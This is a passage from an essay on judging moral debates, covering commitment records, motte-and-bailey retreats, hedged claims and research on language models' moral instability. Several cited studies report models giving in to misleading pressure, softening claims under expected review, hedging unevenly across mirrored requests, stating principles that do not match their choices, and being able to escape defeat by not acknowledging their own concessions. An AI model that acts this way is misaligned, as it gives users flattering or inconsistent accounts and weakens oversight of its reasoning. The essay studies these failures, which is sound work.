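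A language model's confirmation of a paraphrase is weaker evidence of what it meant if the model agrees too easily. As with charges of ambiguity, the questioner can test for this with a deliberate mistake, in this case a paraphrase that is slightly too strong. If the model confirms it, she should rely on the model's original words.

The questioner may also record consequences that the debater never accepted. From C she might infer that the surgeon should not operate on the woman with the burst appendix. This follows only if surgeons always need valid consent, and the debater may think emergencies are an exception. Even when a consequence follows without any extra premise, he may never have considered it. *Consistency of belief* (1971) argues that a rational person does not believe everything that follows from his beliefs, because people accept different sentences in different situations and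 insist on consistency only within each one. A debate is a single situation, so we can reasonably expect more consistency there than across a person's whole life. Still, the questioner should ask the debater about the consequence, so that he can accept it, dispute the inference or retract the original claim.

Walton asks whether a speaker should be allowed to retract a claim once he finds that it implies something he rejects, and leaves the answer to the rules of each kind of dialogue. In a moral debate the speaker should surely be allowed to, since showing a debater what his principle implies is one of the main ways to change his mind. But if he retracts the claim, he should also give up whatever depended on it.

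Conditional claims cause trouble because a summary can easily lose the "if". Someone who records H as a flat claim will think the debater has argued for A again, when he has only said what would follow from G. She may also think G contradicts some earlier remark that most buyers pay a fair price, but he never asserted G. A debater can abuse this by stating everything as a supposition, so the questioner should ask him directly whether he thinks buyers take advantage of poor sellers.

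Moral principles often allow exceptions, and a record that leaves this out will produce false contradictions. Prakken distinguishes *strict* rules from *defeasible* ones. Someone who accepts the premises of a strict rule must accept its conclusion no matter what, while someone who accepts the premises of a defeasible rule must accept its conclusion only if there is no good reason against it. If the debater meant C defeasibly, as "consent is generally invalid if the person has no acceptable alternative", then C is consistent with E and F, and the surgery is an exception.

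The questioner also can't reason backwards from a defeasible rule. In Prakken's example, men usually have no beard, but it doesn't follow that people with beards are usually not men. Likewise, the questioner can't argue that because the woman's consent is valid, she must have had an acceptable alternative.

When the debater claims an exception, the questioner should record the reason for it as a separate claim. If the debater says that surgery is an exception because it benefits the patient, he must either apply the same reason to sellers who benefit overall or give a narrower one.

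### What language models can do so far

A long debate contains more combinations of claims than most people would compare by hand. Forty claims form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, so a language model is a natural choice for the task.

Earlier researchers mostly looked for contradictions between pairs of sentences. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) traces this approach to Dialogue NLI, a 2019 dataset of paired sentences drawn from conversations or descriptions of speakers. For each pair, a program has to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. CDConv, a Chinese dataset from 2022, added whole conversations in which a speaker contradicts something said earlier. A program that judged only pairs could find the apparent conflict between B and D but would miss the real one among C, E and F.

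*VISTA* (2025) provides the most useful recent numbers. It tests a system that checks a dialogue claim by claim and keeps the claims from earlier turns. The test used 500 dialogues, and in 250 of them a model's turn contradicted an earlier one. It scored each model by F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 combines the share of flagged contradictions that were real with the share of real contradictions that the model caught.

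Checking claims without the full dialogue worked badly, and one model scored only 1.6. Adding the dialogue raised GPT-4o's score by 9.3 points and GPT-5's by 61.2, mainly because the models caught contradictions they had missed. With the dialogue included, four of the five models scored higher when they checked claim by claim than when they were simply asked for a verdict. Removing the stored claims lowered most models' scores substantially, and the weaker models' scores fell most. This suggests that a model should have both the stored claims and the full dialogue. However, the dialogues were not designed for this system, and GPT-5 is now more than a year old.

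A model that reasons well from consistent premises may still fail to notice inconsistent ones. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested this on sixteen open-weight models (models that anyone can download), using sets of premises instead of conversations. Five instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, scored zero at detecting contradictions. Of two larger ones, with 24 and 27 billion parameters, one scored 0.003 out of 1 and the other zero. Models trained to reason at length did better, but none reached the benchmark's threshold of 0.95. Even bad guessing would have scored above zero, so the models probably kept drawing conclusions without checking whether the premises were compatible. A questioner should therefore ask for that check explicitly. The test did not include the strongest commercial models, so it provides little evidence about them.

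Debaters who want to avoid refutation will rarely contradict themselves word for word. *RankJudge* (2026) generates artificial conversations with planted faults, and its instructions for self-contradiction forbid obvious reversals. The assistant should instead shift a qualifier, for example by calling something the "primary factor" and later "one of several factors". This imitates hedging well, but the two descriptions are logically compatible, because the most important factor can be one of several. A detector that looks only for logical conflict would therefore correctly pass the second statement. A questioner who had recorded the exact words could see that the claim had weakened and ask whether the debater still held the original.

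Two other projects automate more of the procedure. *SKG-Eval* (2026) distinguishes a model's inconsistencies from changes that the user authorized during the conversation. Its diagnostic test has only six conversations, one for each mechanism it examines, so it can't show how often the method draws this distinction correctly. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a program that records each speaker's public commitments and the premises each claim rests on. When somebody asks about retracting a premise, the program lists the claims that depend on that premise without changing their status. In the kidney debate, such a program could report that A depended on C and leave the questioner to ask what the debater wanted to do about it.

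*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) used commitment stores in actual debates. Its platform, PERSUASIO, uses a language model to classify each sentence as a move, such as a claim, a concession or a retraction, and then update the speakers' stores. It also uses a model to decide whether two differently worded claims are the same. The study ran 192 debates, of which 144 were between models, 36 between a person and a model, and 12 between people. A speaker lost by conceding the opponent's original claim or retracting their own.

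Robinson and colleagues checked the classification of moves against examples that people had labelled, but the main text describes no similar check of the commitment stores. They also acknowledge a flaw in the rule for losing. Each model judged whether it had made a concession or retraction that ended the debate, so a model could avoid defeat by not recognizing one. Somebody other than the debater should keep the record of its commitments, though the debater may confirm or correct it.

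None of these tests measures how well a model tracks commitments in moral argument. PERSUASIO comes closest, because all its debates were about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare, where moral claims are hard to avoid. But Robinson and colleagues were comparing who won the debates with who persuaded readers, and didn't report how many contradictions the system caught or missed. A suitable test would need moral debates with both kinds of conflict in the table planted in them, those that disappear when the senses are recorded and those that appear only when several claims are read together.

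## Telling a retreat from an honest change of mind

A record of commitments can show that a debater's claim has become weaker, but not why. He may have retreated to a motte until the questioner loses interest, or the questioner may have convinced him. Honest changes of mind should be common in ethics, because people tend to state moral principles too broadly and narrow them when somebody raises a case they hadn't considered. Anyone who thinks that consent is invalid whenever a person has no acceptable alternative should weaken that claim on hearing about the woman with the burst appendix.

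*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) follows Walton in treating the revision of a view in light of new considerations as a legitimate part of moral argument. It also draws on Walton and Krabbe's point that a dialogue becomes pointless if a speaker keeps evading commitment or never retracts anything, however strong the counterargument. A judge who penalizes every retreat encourages debaters to stick to their positions. The paper argues that debate research shows the same bias against retreat, where experimenters have treated a debater's concession of a provably false position as noise.

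### Three checks

Suppose a debater has answered an objection to a strong claim by defending a weaker one. The judge can ask:

1. Did he really assert the strong claim?
2. Did he openly withdraw it?
3. Does his conclusion, or anything he says later, still rely on it?

The first check depends on the debater's exact words, which may not be enough to decide it. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is true although most mosquitoes don't, and "payment coerces poor sellers" could be a claim about all of them, most of them or a few. If a reasonable listener could have understood the claim in more than one way, the judge should treat the check as undecided. A debater's complaint that his critic has misread him doesn't decide it either. Boudry and Braeckman (2011), in *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms*, remark that a skilled pseudoscientist switches between versions of his theory and may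 "exploit his own equivocations to accuse his critics of misrepresenting his position".

The second check is whether the debater says he no longer holds the strong claim. "My point is simply that poverty puts people under pressure" doesn't pass, because he could say it while still holding that claim. "That's a fair objection" doesn't pass either, since language models freely produce the phrase before repeating their earlier statements.

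The third check is the most important. The judge should replace the strong claim in the argument with the weaker one and see whether the conclusion still follows, which takes more than searching for the original wording.

| Did he assert the strong claim? | Did he openly withdraw it? | Does he still rely on it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Honest revision |
| Yes | Yes or no | Yes, without a new argument for it | Motte-and-bailey shift |
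| No | He had nothing to withdraw | No | Clarification of a claim the critic misread |
| Yes | No | Not so far | Unresolved |
| No, or the record leaves it open | Any answer | Yes, or the record leaves it open | Unresolved |

The words "without a new argument for it" matter because a debater is entitled to reopen the question with a better defence of his original claim.

### The four outcomes in the kidney debate

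The debater opposing payment has argued that payment coerces poor sellers, so their consent is invalid. When the questioner asks who is threatening the sellers, the debater answers that poverty puts people under pressure. Whether this is a retreat or an honest change of mind depends on what he says next.

He might say, "I withdraw the claim that payment coerces them, and I no longer say that their consent is invalid. I still think clinics should give them independent advice before they decide." This is an honest revision. Pressure is a good reason to offer advice, so his new conclusion needs only the weaker claim. "Honest" describes what he does in the debate, so the judge doesn't need to know whether he still privately believes that payment coerces people.

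Suppose he says instead that a court should treat the seller's consent form as void. He hasn't repeated the word "coerce", but the substitution gives "Poverty puts people under pressure, so the form is void", and by that reasoning an employment contract would be void if the worker badly needed the money. His conclusion depends on the strong claim or something equally strong, so this is a motte-and-bailey shift. It would be one even if he had openly withdrawn the strong claim first, because he went on to argue as if he hadn't.

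A reply is a clarification only if the original words already made the narrower claim. Suppose he first said "payment *can* coerce poor sellers", and his example was a husband who threatens his wife until she sells a kidney and gives him the money. If the questioner objects that most sellers face no threat, she has misread him, and the judge should correct her. The "can" was there before she objected, unlike the one in Jason's exchange about selfish Henry. The third check still applies. His claim is a reason to interview sellers away from their families, but it doesn't show that poor sellers in general give invalid consent.

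A debater may make a strong claim, then say only that poverty puts people under pressure before the debate turns to waiting lists. The case is then unresolved, because he has neither given up the strong claim nor used it again. The questioner should ask him directly whether he still holds it. If the debate ends before she can, the judge should give him no credit for the strong claim and no penalty for a shift.

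Language models probably produce many unresolved cases. Henselmans and colleagues gave nine models 200 ambiguous moral dilemmas, identified the type of argument each model used, and asked it the standard critical questions for that type. Two of the nine, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then each scored the defences, including their own, partly on whether the model had held a stable position. Only 144 of 6,778 scores (2.1%) were for a contradiction or an abandoned argument. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the least stable of the nine, got that score 9.3% of the time and the middle score, for hedging or weakening its position, 75% of the time. The models mostly added conditions after the questions, usually without retracting anything.

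Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can't show whether a narrower claim was justified. It also can't identify a motte-and-bailey shift, because the exchange ended after the model answered the questions, so it had no later turn in which to return to the stronger claim.

### The return test

To find out whether a debater has really given up a claim, the questioner can wait several turns and then ask about a conclusion that only the bailey would support. For example, the questioner could ask, "A poor man sold a kidney. Nobody threatened or misled him. Should a court find that the clinic operated without his valid consent?" The bailey supports a yes, given the debater's other premise that coerced consent is invalid, but the motte doesn't. The question also leaves out the word "coerce", which might remind the debater of what he conceded. A question about banning kidney sales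 would be a worse test, because he could support a ban for reasons unrelated to coercion, such as the medical risk to sellers or the effect on unpaid donation.

She should also ask about something the motte does support, such as a duty to offer sellers independent advice. If he says no to the court and yes to the advice, his position fits the weaker claim. If he says no to both, he has not returned to the bailey, but he may have become cautious about everything.

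If he says yes to the court, she should ask why before accusing him. He may say that payment coerced the man, in which case he has returned to the bailey. Or he may say that the clinic took advantage of the man's lack of alternatives, a different argument that he now has to defend.

Passing the test once is limited evidence of a real change of mind, because a debater who sees what the question is for can give the safe answer. The questioner should mix the question in with others about policy. A debater can also fail the test after honestly changing his mind. Someone who has said for years that payment coerces the poor may say it again out of habit an hour after giving up the claim. The questioner should quote his withdrawal and let him correct himself. If he drops the answer, the judge can treat it as a slip, though that explanation is less plausible the third time it happens.

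### When different speakers defend the motte and the bailey

The three checks are about one speaker's claims, but sometimes one person asserts the bailey and another defends the motte. Suppose a campaigner says that payment coerces poor sellers, and an ethicist has written only that poverty puts them under pressure. The ethicist never asserted the strong claim, so she has nothing to withdraw. The campaigner is at fault if he answers objections by citing her article and then repeats his own claim, because her article defends only the weaker one. The questioner can ask the ethicist whether she agrees with him. If she says she doesn't, he can no longer use her article to defend his claim.

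Two debaters on the same team win or lose together, so the judge should keep one commitment store for the team and let either member withdraw a claim on behalf of both. Otherwise, one could make bold claims while the other defends modest ones.

Copies of a language model are harder to classify as one speaker or several. They come from the same training, but a copy in one conversation normally can't see what another has said. If one user hears that payment coerces the poor and another hears only that poverty creates pressure, neither conversation contains a shift. If several copies work as a single debater and share a record, they should share a commitment store, as a team does. Otherwise it seems fairer to treat them as separate speakers, and to hold anyone who quotes them together as "the model's view" responsible for reconciling the quotations.

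Copies of a model may not share a view, in which case they have no bailey, or bolder claim, to return to after a retreat. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, cite a study by Cheng and colleagues in which models shown opposing framings of everyday conflicts affirmed both moral perspectives in nearly half of the cases.

### Revisions that protect a claim from refutation

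A debater can also escape refutation by changing what counts as evidence against his claim. The three checks don't detect this because he never weakens the claim. Boudry and Braeckman, who study the general pattern in pseudoscience, define an *immunizing strategy* as an argument that supports a belief system from outside and makes it more or less invulnerable to reasoning or evidence. An *epistemic defense mechanism* has the same effect but is part of the belief system's own structure.

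Suppose the questioner cites a survey in which kidney sellers say that nobody forced them, and the debater replies that coerced people often believe they acted freely. This reply is an immunizing strategy if he adds the idea only after hearing about the survey, but a defense mechanism if it was part of his theory of coercion from the start.

Boudry and Braeckman distinguish five types of these devices. *Here be Dragons*, Boudry's 2011 dissertation, lists them as conceptual equivocations and moving targets, postdiction and feedback loops, conspiracy thinking, changing the rules of play, and invisible escape clauses. The first is the closest to a motte-and-bailey shift. The reply about the survey is more like an escape clause, because it excuses the theory from evidence that would otherwise count against it.

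Revising a theory to protect it is often reasonable. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to its calculated position. The revision protected Newton's theory, but it also predicted where the new planet would be, and observers could have found nothing there.

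The debater's reply about the survey may also be true, since a seller whose family is threatening him might well say that he is acting freely. The questioner should ask how anyone could tell such a seller from one who really is free. If the debater suggests interviewing sellers in private, or asking them again several years later, he has risked being shown wrong, and his reply deserves to be taken seriously. If he would count both "I was forced" and "I wasn't forced" as signs of coercion, no survey could test his claim.

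The same question helps with weakened claims. "Payment coerces sellers whose creditors threaten them" is much narrower than the original, but it specifies a group that people can investigate and no longer covers any other sellers. "Payment may raise concerns about coercion" leaves unclear which sellers the claim no longer covers.

### Whether the model would have changed its answer anyway

All of this assumes that the debater had a position to begin with. A language model might weaken a claim mainly because its moral judgments are unstable, rather than in response to the objection.

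Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured this instability using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. For each post, four models blamed the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or gave no verdict. Another model then rewrote the posts in ways meant to preserve the moral conflict, and the four models judged them again. The study counted any change from a model's usual verdict on the original post as a "flip".

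Small edits, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. That is little more than noise, because the models changed about 4% to 13% of their verdicts when they judged the same text again. Retelling the story from a different point of view flipped 24.3%. Short additions meant to persuade, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", flipped 10.8%, though some of those changes may have been reasonable responses to new information.

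In one case, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious. Most of the models blamed nobody. When his closing question was replaced with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four models blamed him.

The format of the question mattered even more. The models blamed the narrator in 38.2% of cases when they had to choose a verdict, but in only 9.2% when they received the story without instructions, where they often gave sympathetic advice instead. A program sorted those free-form answers into verdicts, and human readers agreed only moderately about the categories, so the exact figure is uncertain. A judge could easily mistake this difference between formats for a retreat. If a questioner first asks a model for a verdict and later asks it to "talk through" the same case, the second answer may be weaker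 because she asked for something different.

These flips can't have been attempts to escape refutation, since nobody had objected. The study therefore shows that a change of moral position is poor evidence of strategy unless it happens more often after an objection than without one. It doesn't rule out strategic retreats, because it tested single answers rather than debates, used four models from 2025 or earlier, and looked for changed verdicts, which are not the same as weakened claims.

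The usual rate of change also varies from model to model. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models debated everyday dilemmas with each other. In one pairing, Gemini changed its first verdict in 41.2% of dilemmas, while its opponent did so in 0.6%. A single change of mind would therefore be unusual for the opponent but not for Gemini.

### Whether the model gives way to any pressure

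A model may also drop a claim just because somebody disagrees with it. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models distinguish pressure towards a right answer from pressure towards a wrong one. Nine models answered 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two options. They then answered the questions again with a "nudge", a remark, given without reasons, that experts or most people favoured one option. Varying the prompts and the strength of the nudges produced 972,000 responses.

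Kim and Flanigan's harmful compliance rate (HCR) is the share of initially correct answers that a model abandoned after a misleading nudge. Their beneficial compliance rate (BCR) is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrected after a helpful one. The ratio A = BCR/HCR is above 1 if the model follows helpful nudges more readily than misleading ones. For moral questions, "correct" means only that the answer matched the label in ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments.

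| Average over nine models, strong nudges | Correct before any nudge | HCR | BCR | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 69.1% | 31.8% | 40.2% | 1.58 |
| Moral questions | 50.3% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 1.04 |

The last column averages the nine models' separate ratios, so it differs from the ratio of the averages. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models are "direction-blind" in ethics, meaning they follow good and bad pressure alike.

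That conclusion seems stronger than the evidence, because the models matched only 50.3% of the moral labels before any nudge, and guessing would match half. Both rates measure how often a model gives up its first answer under opposing pressure, and they differ only in whether that answer matched the label. If a model's answers have no relation to the labels, the two rates should be about equal, even if the model has firm moral views and defends them sensibly. The near-chance score might reflect a problem with the questions or their two-option format.

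The models gave up more than a third of their moral answers on average when told that experts or the majority disagreed, a finding that doesn't depend on the labels. The rate ranged from about 10% for Llama-3.1-70B to 68% for GPT-4o-mini. Some deference to experts is reasonable, but a debater who gives up an answer for this reason hasn't been refuted. Asking the models to reason before answering raised both moral rates to about 51%. Telling them to judge independently lowered both to about 17%, so it also made them less likely to accept correction.

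Kim and Flanigan also examined 500 pieces of written reasoning from cases where a model gave in to a misleading nudge. The model worked the nudge into its reasoning in 81.6% of the moral cases, and reached the benchmark answer before switching at the end in only 16%. A model can therefore argue fluently for a change of mind that an appeal to authority caused. The judge should assess that argument, but shouldn't assume that it explains the change.

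Persistent questioning can make models retreat even from positions they stated firmly. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) repeatedly challenged models on claims they had rejected in terms such as "absolutely incorrect", and reports that every model eventually accepted the claim or suspended judgment. Some newer models resisted appeals to their relationship with the user but gave way to challenges about knowledge or the argument itself. Suspending judgment is a much smaller change than accepting a falsehood, and the study had no human comparison group.

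The prospect of criticism alone can make a model retreat. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), models revised paragraphs from research papers. They softened 3% to 11% of the original claims when asked to polish the text, and 14% to 33% when the prompt mentioned review. GPT models also retracted claims outright, and one wrote "we therefore do not claim" about an advantage that the original paragraph had asserted. Those retractions would pass the second check, although nobody had presented evidence against the claims.

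None of these studies can detect a motte-and-bailey shift, because none of them checks whether the model later returns to the claim it abandoned. But they do suggest a control. Before concluding that the surgery case changed a model's mind, the questioner can tell another copy "I don't think that's right" without giving a reason. If that copy retreats just as readily, the argument probably didn't cause the first one to retreat.

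### When stated reasons don't match the choice

The last rival explanation is that a model's stated principles have little to do with what it decides. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife. Other models classified the responses using psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles.

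Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the responses, compared with roughly 20% in the human figures that Kasat and colleagues use. They suggest that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally underlies it, which they call "moral ventriloquism". Only some models gave reasons from the highest stages for choices that fitted stage 3 or 4, a mismatch they call "moral decoupling". Overall, reasons and choices were strongly associated, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

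The mismatch between what the model says and how it acts appeared when nobody was applying pressure, so it is hard to see what the model would have been evading. It still looks a little like a motte-and-bailey shift. Kasat and colleagues distinguish the mismatch from yielding to users because there was no pressure, and say their evidence doesn't prove that training causes it.

The measurement is also open to doubt. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people at any stage can decide for or against stealing the drug. Calling a choice "stage 3" therefore requires a guess about the reason behind it, which is the thing in question. Still, the study gives a judge some reason to ask a model to decide a particular case rather than rely on its statement of principle.

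### Repeating the return test

The question about the court does that, and a user can repeat it in separate branches of a conversation, as in the cross-examination test. She asks it in 20 branches before raising any objection, in 20 more just after the model has answered the objection, and in another 20 after five turns on a different subject. The invented figures below show three possible results.

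| Copies that say the seller's consent was invalid | Before the objection | Just after it | Five turns later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Model D | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Model E | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Model E seems to have no settled view that the objection could change. Model D gave up its view and didn't go back to it, which could be an honest revision or compliance. The user can tell which by repeating the test with only "I don't think that's right" in place of the objection.

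Only Model C shows the pattern of a motte-and-bailey shift, but it may have forgotten its concession during the five turns. To check, the user can quote the concession to 20 more copies just before asking about the court. If only about five say that the consent was invalid, forgetting explains the return to that claim at least as well as strategy does. If 17 still say so, she should ask them what has changed since they conceded the point.

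## Measuring how much a hedged answer says

The return test works only if the debater made a strong claim that he could go back to, and a debater who hedges from the start never makes one. If he opens with "payment may raise concerns about consent", his commitment store will show no retreat, and every copy of him will explain the sentence in the same harmless way. The questioner instead has to find out how much he has claimed.

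### Three reasons to qualify a claim

A speaker may qualify a claim for any of three reasons:

- to report uncertainty, as in "Payment probably invalidates a poor seller's consent";
- to limit its scope, as in "A seller's consent is invalid if his creditors are threatening him";
- to avoid commitment, as in "Payment may raise concerns about consent".

Ethics needs the first two. Aristotle writes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that an educated person looks for only as much precision as a subject allows, and that it is as foolish to accept probable reasoning from a mathematician as to demand proofs from an orator. He argues that good things don't benefit everyone. Wealth has ruined some people and courage has ruined others, so writers on ethics must be content with conclusions that hold for the most part.

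This is a good defence of "usually" and principles with exceptions, but it doesn't help the third speaker, because a conclusion that holds for the most part still tells us something about most cases.

Readers can't tell from the wording alone which kind of qualification a debater has made. For example, a doctor who hasn't yet spoken to the seller in private can honestly say, "The seller may be under threat."

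### What the claim excludes

The philosopher Karl Popper held that the more a theory rules out, the more content it has. A simple test of how much content a hedged claim has is therefore to ask what would show that it is false.

Suppose a clinic has paid 100 poor people for a kidney each, and the debaters have agreed on how to decide whether payment invalidated each seller's consent. The number of invalid consents can range from 0 to 100, so there are 101 possible results.

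| Version of the claim | What would refute it | Results excluded, out of 101 | What it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Payment always invalidates a poor seller's consent" | One seller whose consent was valid | 100 | Treating every consent form as void |
| "Payment usually invalidates a poor seller's consent" | 50 or more sellers whose consent was valid | 51 | Presuming that a form is void until the clinic shows otherwise |
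| "Payment sometimes invalidates a poor seller's consent" | Valid consent from all 100 | 1 | Interviewing every seller |
| "Payment may raise concerns about consent" | Nothing the clinic could find | 0 | Looking into the matter |

Each version follows from the one above it, so anything that refutes a version also refutes every stronger one. This determines how the versions rank by strength, but the numbers are less reliable because they depend on how the questioner divides up the possibilities.

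If all 101 results were equally likely, the four versions in the table would have about a 1%, 50%, 99% and 100% chance of being true. In the early 1950s, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap defined one measure of a statement's content as one minus its probability. By that measure, a debater who moves down the table loses exactly as much content as he gains in probability of being right.

A judge who penalizes only refuted claims therefore encourages debaters to choose the weaker versions lower in the table, while rewarding boldness encourages them to overclaim. It seems better to compare the claim with the conclusion the debater wants to draw from it. A debater who thinks a court should treat every poor seller's form as void needs the first version. "Payment may raise concerns" is true but too weak to support that conclusion.

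A claim with limited scope is hard to place in this ranking. If creditors have threatened ten of the 100 sellers, then "a seller's consent is invalid if his creditors are threatening him" leaves open whether the other 90 sellers' consent was valid. But one threatened seller whose consent was valid would refute it, so for those ten sellers it is as definite as "always".

The test undervalues reports of uncertainty. No result would contradict "I'm 70% confident that payment usually invalidates consent", because the speaker has allowed a 30% chance that it doesn't. Yet this is much more informative than saying that payment "may" invalidate consent, which gives no probability to compare with results. If the speaker gives 70% to each of 50 checkable claims, about 35 should turn out true, and if only 15 do, he was overconfident.

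### Questions that force content

The questioner can first ask the debater to name a case where his claim fails. Someone who says "usually" should be able to describe one, and she can then vary the details to find out where his exceptions stop. A debater who answers "there isn't one" could believe the "always" version, or his claim could be empty. She can find out which by asking what such a case would look like if it existed. He can describe one, such as a poor seller whose consent was valid, unless his claim is empty.

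She can also ask for a probability, or a reason why none applies. Probabilities suit the factual parts of the argument, such as what share of sellers would refuse the money if they had another way to pay their debts. The debater can give a range, as long as it excludes some values. For the moral part, he may have a good reason not to give a probability. Saying "It's a complex issue" doesn't explain the refusal, but he might say that validity has borderline cases and that this seller is one of them, which is a definite view about the seller.

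A stated probability can be as uninformative as a vague word, since nobody has an answer key for scoring moral confidence and a debater can say "70%" without penalty. Its main use is for checking whether the debater's later arguments are consistent with it. A debater who is 70% confident at turn 2 shouldn't argue at turn 8 as if he were certain.

The third question is which action the debater's view rules out. Suppose a clinic plans to remove a kidney tomorrow from a man who is selling it because he has no other way to pay his rent. A debater who is very unsure about consent can still say that the surgeon should wait until an independent adviser has spoken to the man. If the debater's view doesn't rule out operating, waiting or refusing, the questioner should ask whether he thinks all three are permissible. If he says yes, he has taken a real moral position, because it rules out blaming the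 surgeon for any of them.

Of these questions, this is probably the most useful in ethics, because answering it doesn't require a number or a theory of consent. If a debater won't answer any of them, the judge can treat that as a refusal to answer under cross-examination and not let him use the claim later.

### Asking the mirrored question

The last question is the original one with the sides exchanged. The questioner asks, "What harm would allowing payment do to poor people?" and then, "What harm would forbidding payment do to poor people?" Suppose the debater who opposes payment answers the first with "It will exploit them" and the second with "Some have suggested that it could, in certain circumstances, limit their options". If the evidence for the two harms is about equally good, uncertainty can't explain why he hedged only the answer that hurts his side.

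The strictest way to mirror a question is to replace its claim with a direct denial. Someone who is 70% confident that a seller's consent is invalid should be 30% confident that it is valid. If a model gives a 70% probability that the consent is invalid in one branch of a conversation and a 60% probability that it is valid in another, its answers add up to 130%.

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models for political bias with mirrored requests. They paired subjects such as socialism and capitalism and asked models to argue for and against each. One AI judge used a list of 38 rhetorical techniques to compare the two answers in each pair, looking for differences such as caveats attached to only one side. Another judge scored how directly each answer helped the user. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity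 but declined to attack Islam, offering instead to criticize particular doctrines or movements.

GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for consistency and 76.3% for helpfulness. The highest-scoring commercial model, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. These figures suggest that uneven treatment is common, though "manipulation" is a strong word for it. Socialism and capitalism have different histories, so even fair answers about them would differ. A questioner in a moral debate can avoid this problem by keeping the facts fixed and reversing only the claim. GPT-5.5 was also the judge for the reported scores, although Phan and colleagues say that other judges ranked the models in the same order.

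Equal hedging is much weaker evidence, because a sincerely unsure debater and one who never commits to anything will both hedge both answers. Under Phan and colleagues' scoring, a model that answers every request with caveats looks consistent and does badly only on helpfulness. They found that training for consistency alone pushed a model towards this uniform caution, so they rewarded helpfulness as well. With both rewards, Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, rose from 20.9% to 61.5% on consistency and from 51.6% to 95.1% on helpfulness.

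Unequal hedging can be stronger evidence of strategy than equal hedging is of sincerity. Suppose, for illustration, that strategic hedgers hedge unequally on 60% of mirrored pairs and sincere ones on 10%, and that a judge starts out thinking a debater is equally likely to be either. Unequal hedging on one pair raises the probability that the debater is strategic from 50% to 86%, while equal hedging lowers it only to 31%.

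With a language model, the 10% may be too low. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) found that many models change their position on a moral dilemma when it is reworded without changing its content. Two mirrored answers may therefore differ just because one question contains a "not". As in the branching test, the questioner should ask each version several times, in several wordings, and check whether the caveats consistently favour one side.

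She can also tell a fresh copy of the model to argue for payment. If the caveats now attach to the harms of allowing it, they follow the side the model was told to defend. If they stay on the same claims as before, the model may be responding to the evidence or may have a standing bias, and she will have to check the evidence herself to find out which.

### How researchers classify politicians' non-answers

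Psychologists have studied evasive answers for decades, mostly in political interviews. Janet Bavelas and her colleagues call them equivocation, by which they mean any communication that isn't straightforward. This is much wider than using one word in two senses. The psychologist Peter Bull sets out their four dimensions in The Psychologist's *Slippery politicians?* (2003):

- sender, or how far the reply gives the speaker's own opinion;
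- clarity, or how easy it is to understand;
- receiver, or how far it addresses the person who asked;
- context, or how directly it answers the question.

The answer "Payment may raise concerns about consent" does well on clarity because it is easy to understand. It fails on sender because it leaves out who is concerned. If the question was whether the seller's consent is valid, it also fails on context because it doesn't answer that question.

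Bavelas and her colleagues attribute equivocation more to the situation than to the speaker's character. People equivocate when they have to reply and every direct answer would have bad consequences. For example, if a friend asks whether you like an unsuitable present she gave you, a direct answer would either be a lie or hurt her feelings, so you say that you appreciate her thoughtfulness.

Bull tested this idea on politicians by measuring their reply rate, the share of questions they answer directly. It was 46% in 33 televised interviews with British party leaders, compared with 79% in three interviews with people who weren't politicians, one of them Diana, Princess of Wales. Three interviews are a small sample, and better evidence comes from six broadcasts during the 2001 election, when the same leaders took questions from both journalists and the public. They answered 73% of the public's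 questions and 47% of the journalists'. The journalists also asked a much higher share of questions to which any direct answer would do damage (58%, against 19% for the public).

David Dimbleby, for example, asked Tony Blair whether he was ashamed of British railways. A yes would have condemned Blair's own government, which had been in power for four years, and hardly anyone would have believed a no. Blair said he was "not proud" of them. Replacing a word, here "ashamed", with the denial of its opposite is one of the devices on Jason's list.

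A questioner should therefore check the question before she counts a hedge against the debater. Even an honest opponent of payment would be evasive if she asked him, "Are you happy to let patients die for the sake of a definition?" He could answer "Is this man's consent valid?" plainly without harming his case.

In *The analysis of political equivocation by British political leaders*, Bull later identified 43 techniques of not replying. A judge can manage with fewer, and the most useful distinction is between overt evasion, where the speaker openly declines to answer, and covert evasion, where he doesn't acknowledge that he is evading. In the University of York's *Theresa May–the evasive prime minister*, Bull describes May's evasions as covert. She ignored the question in 43% of them and answered her own modified version of it in 26%.

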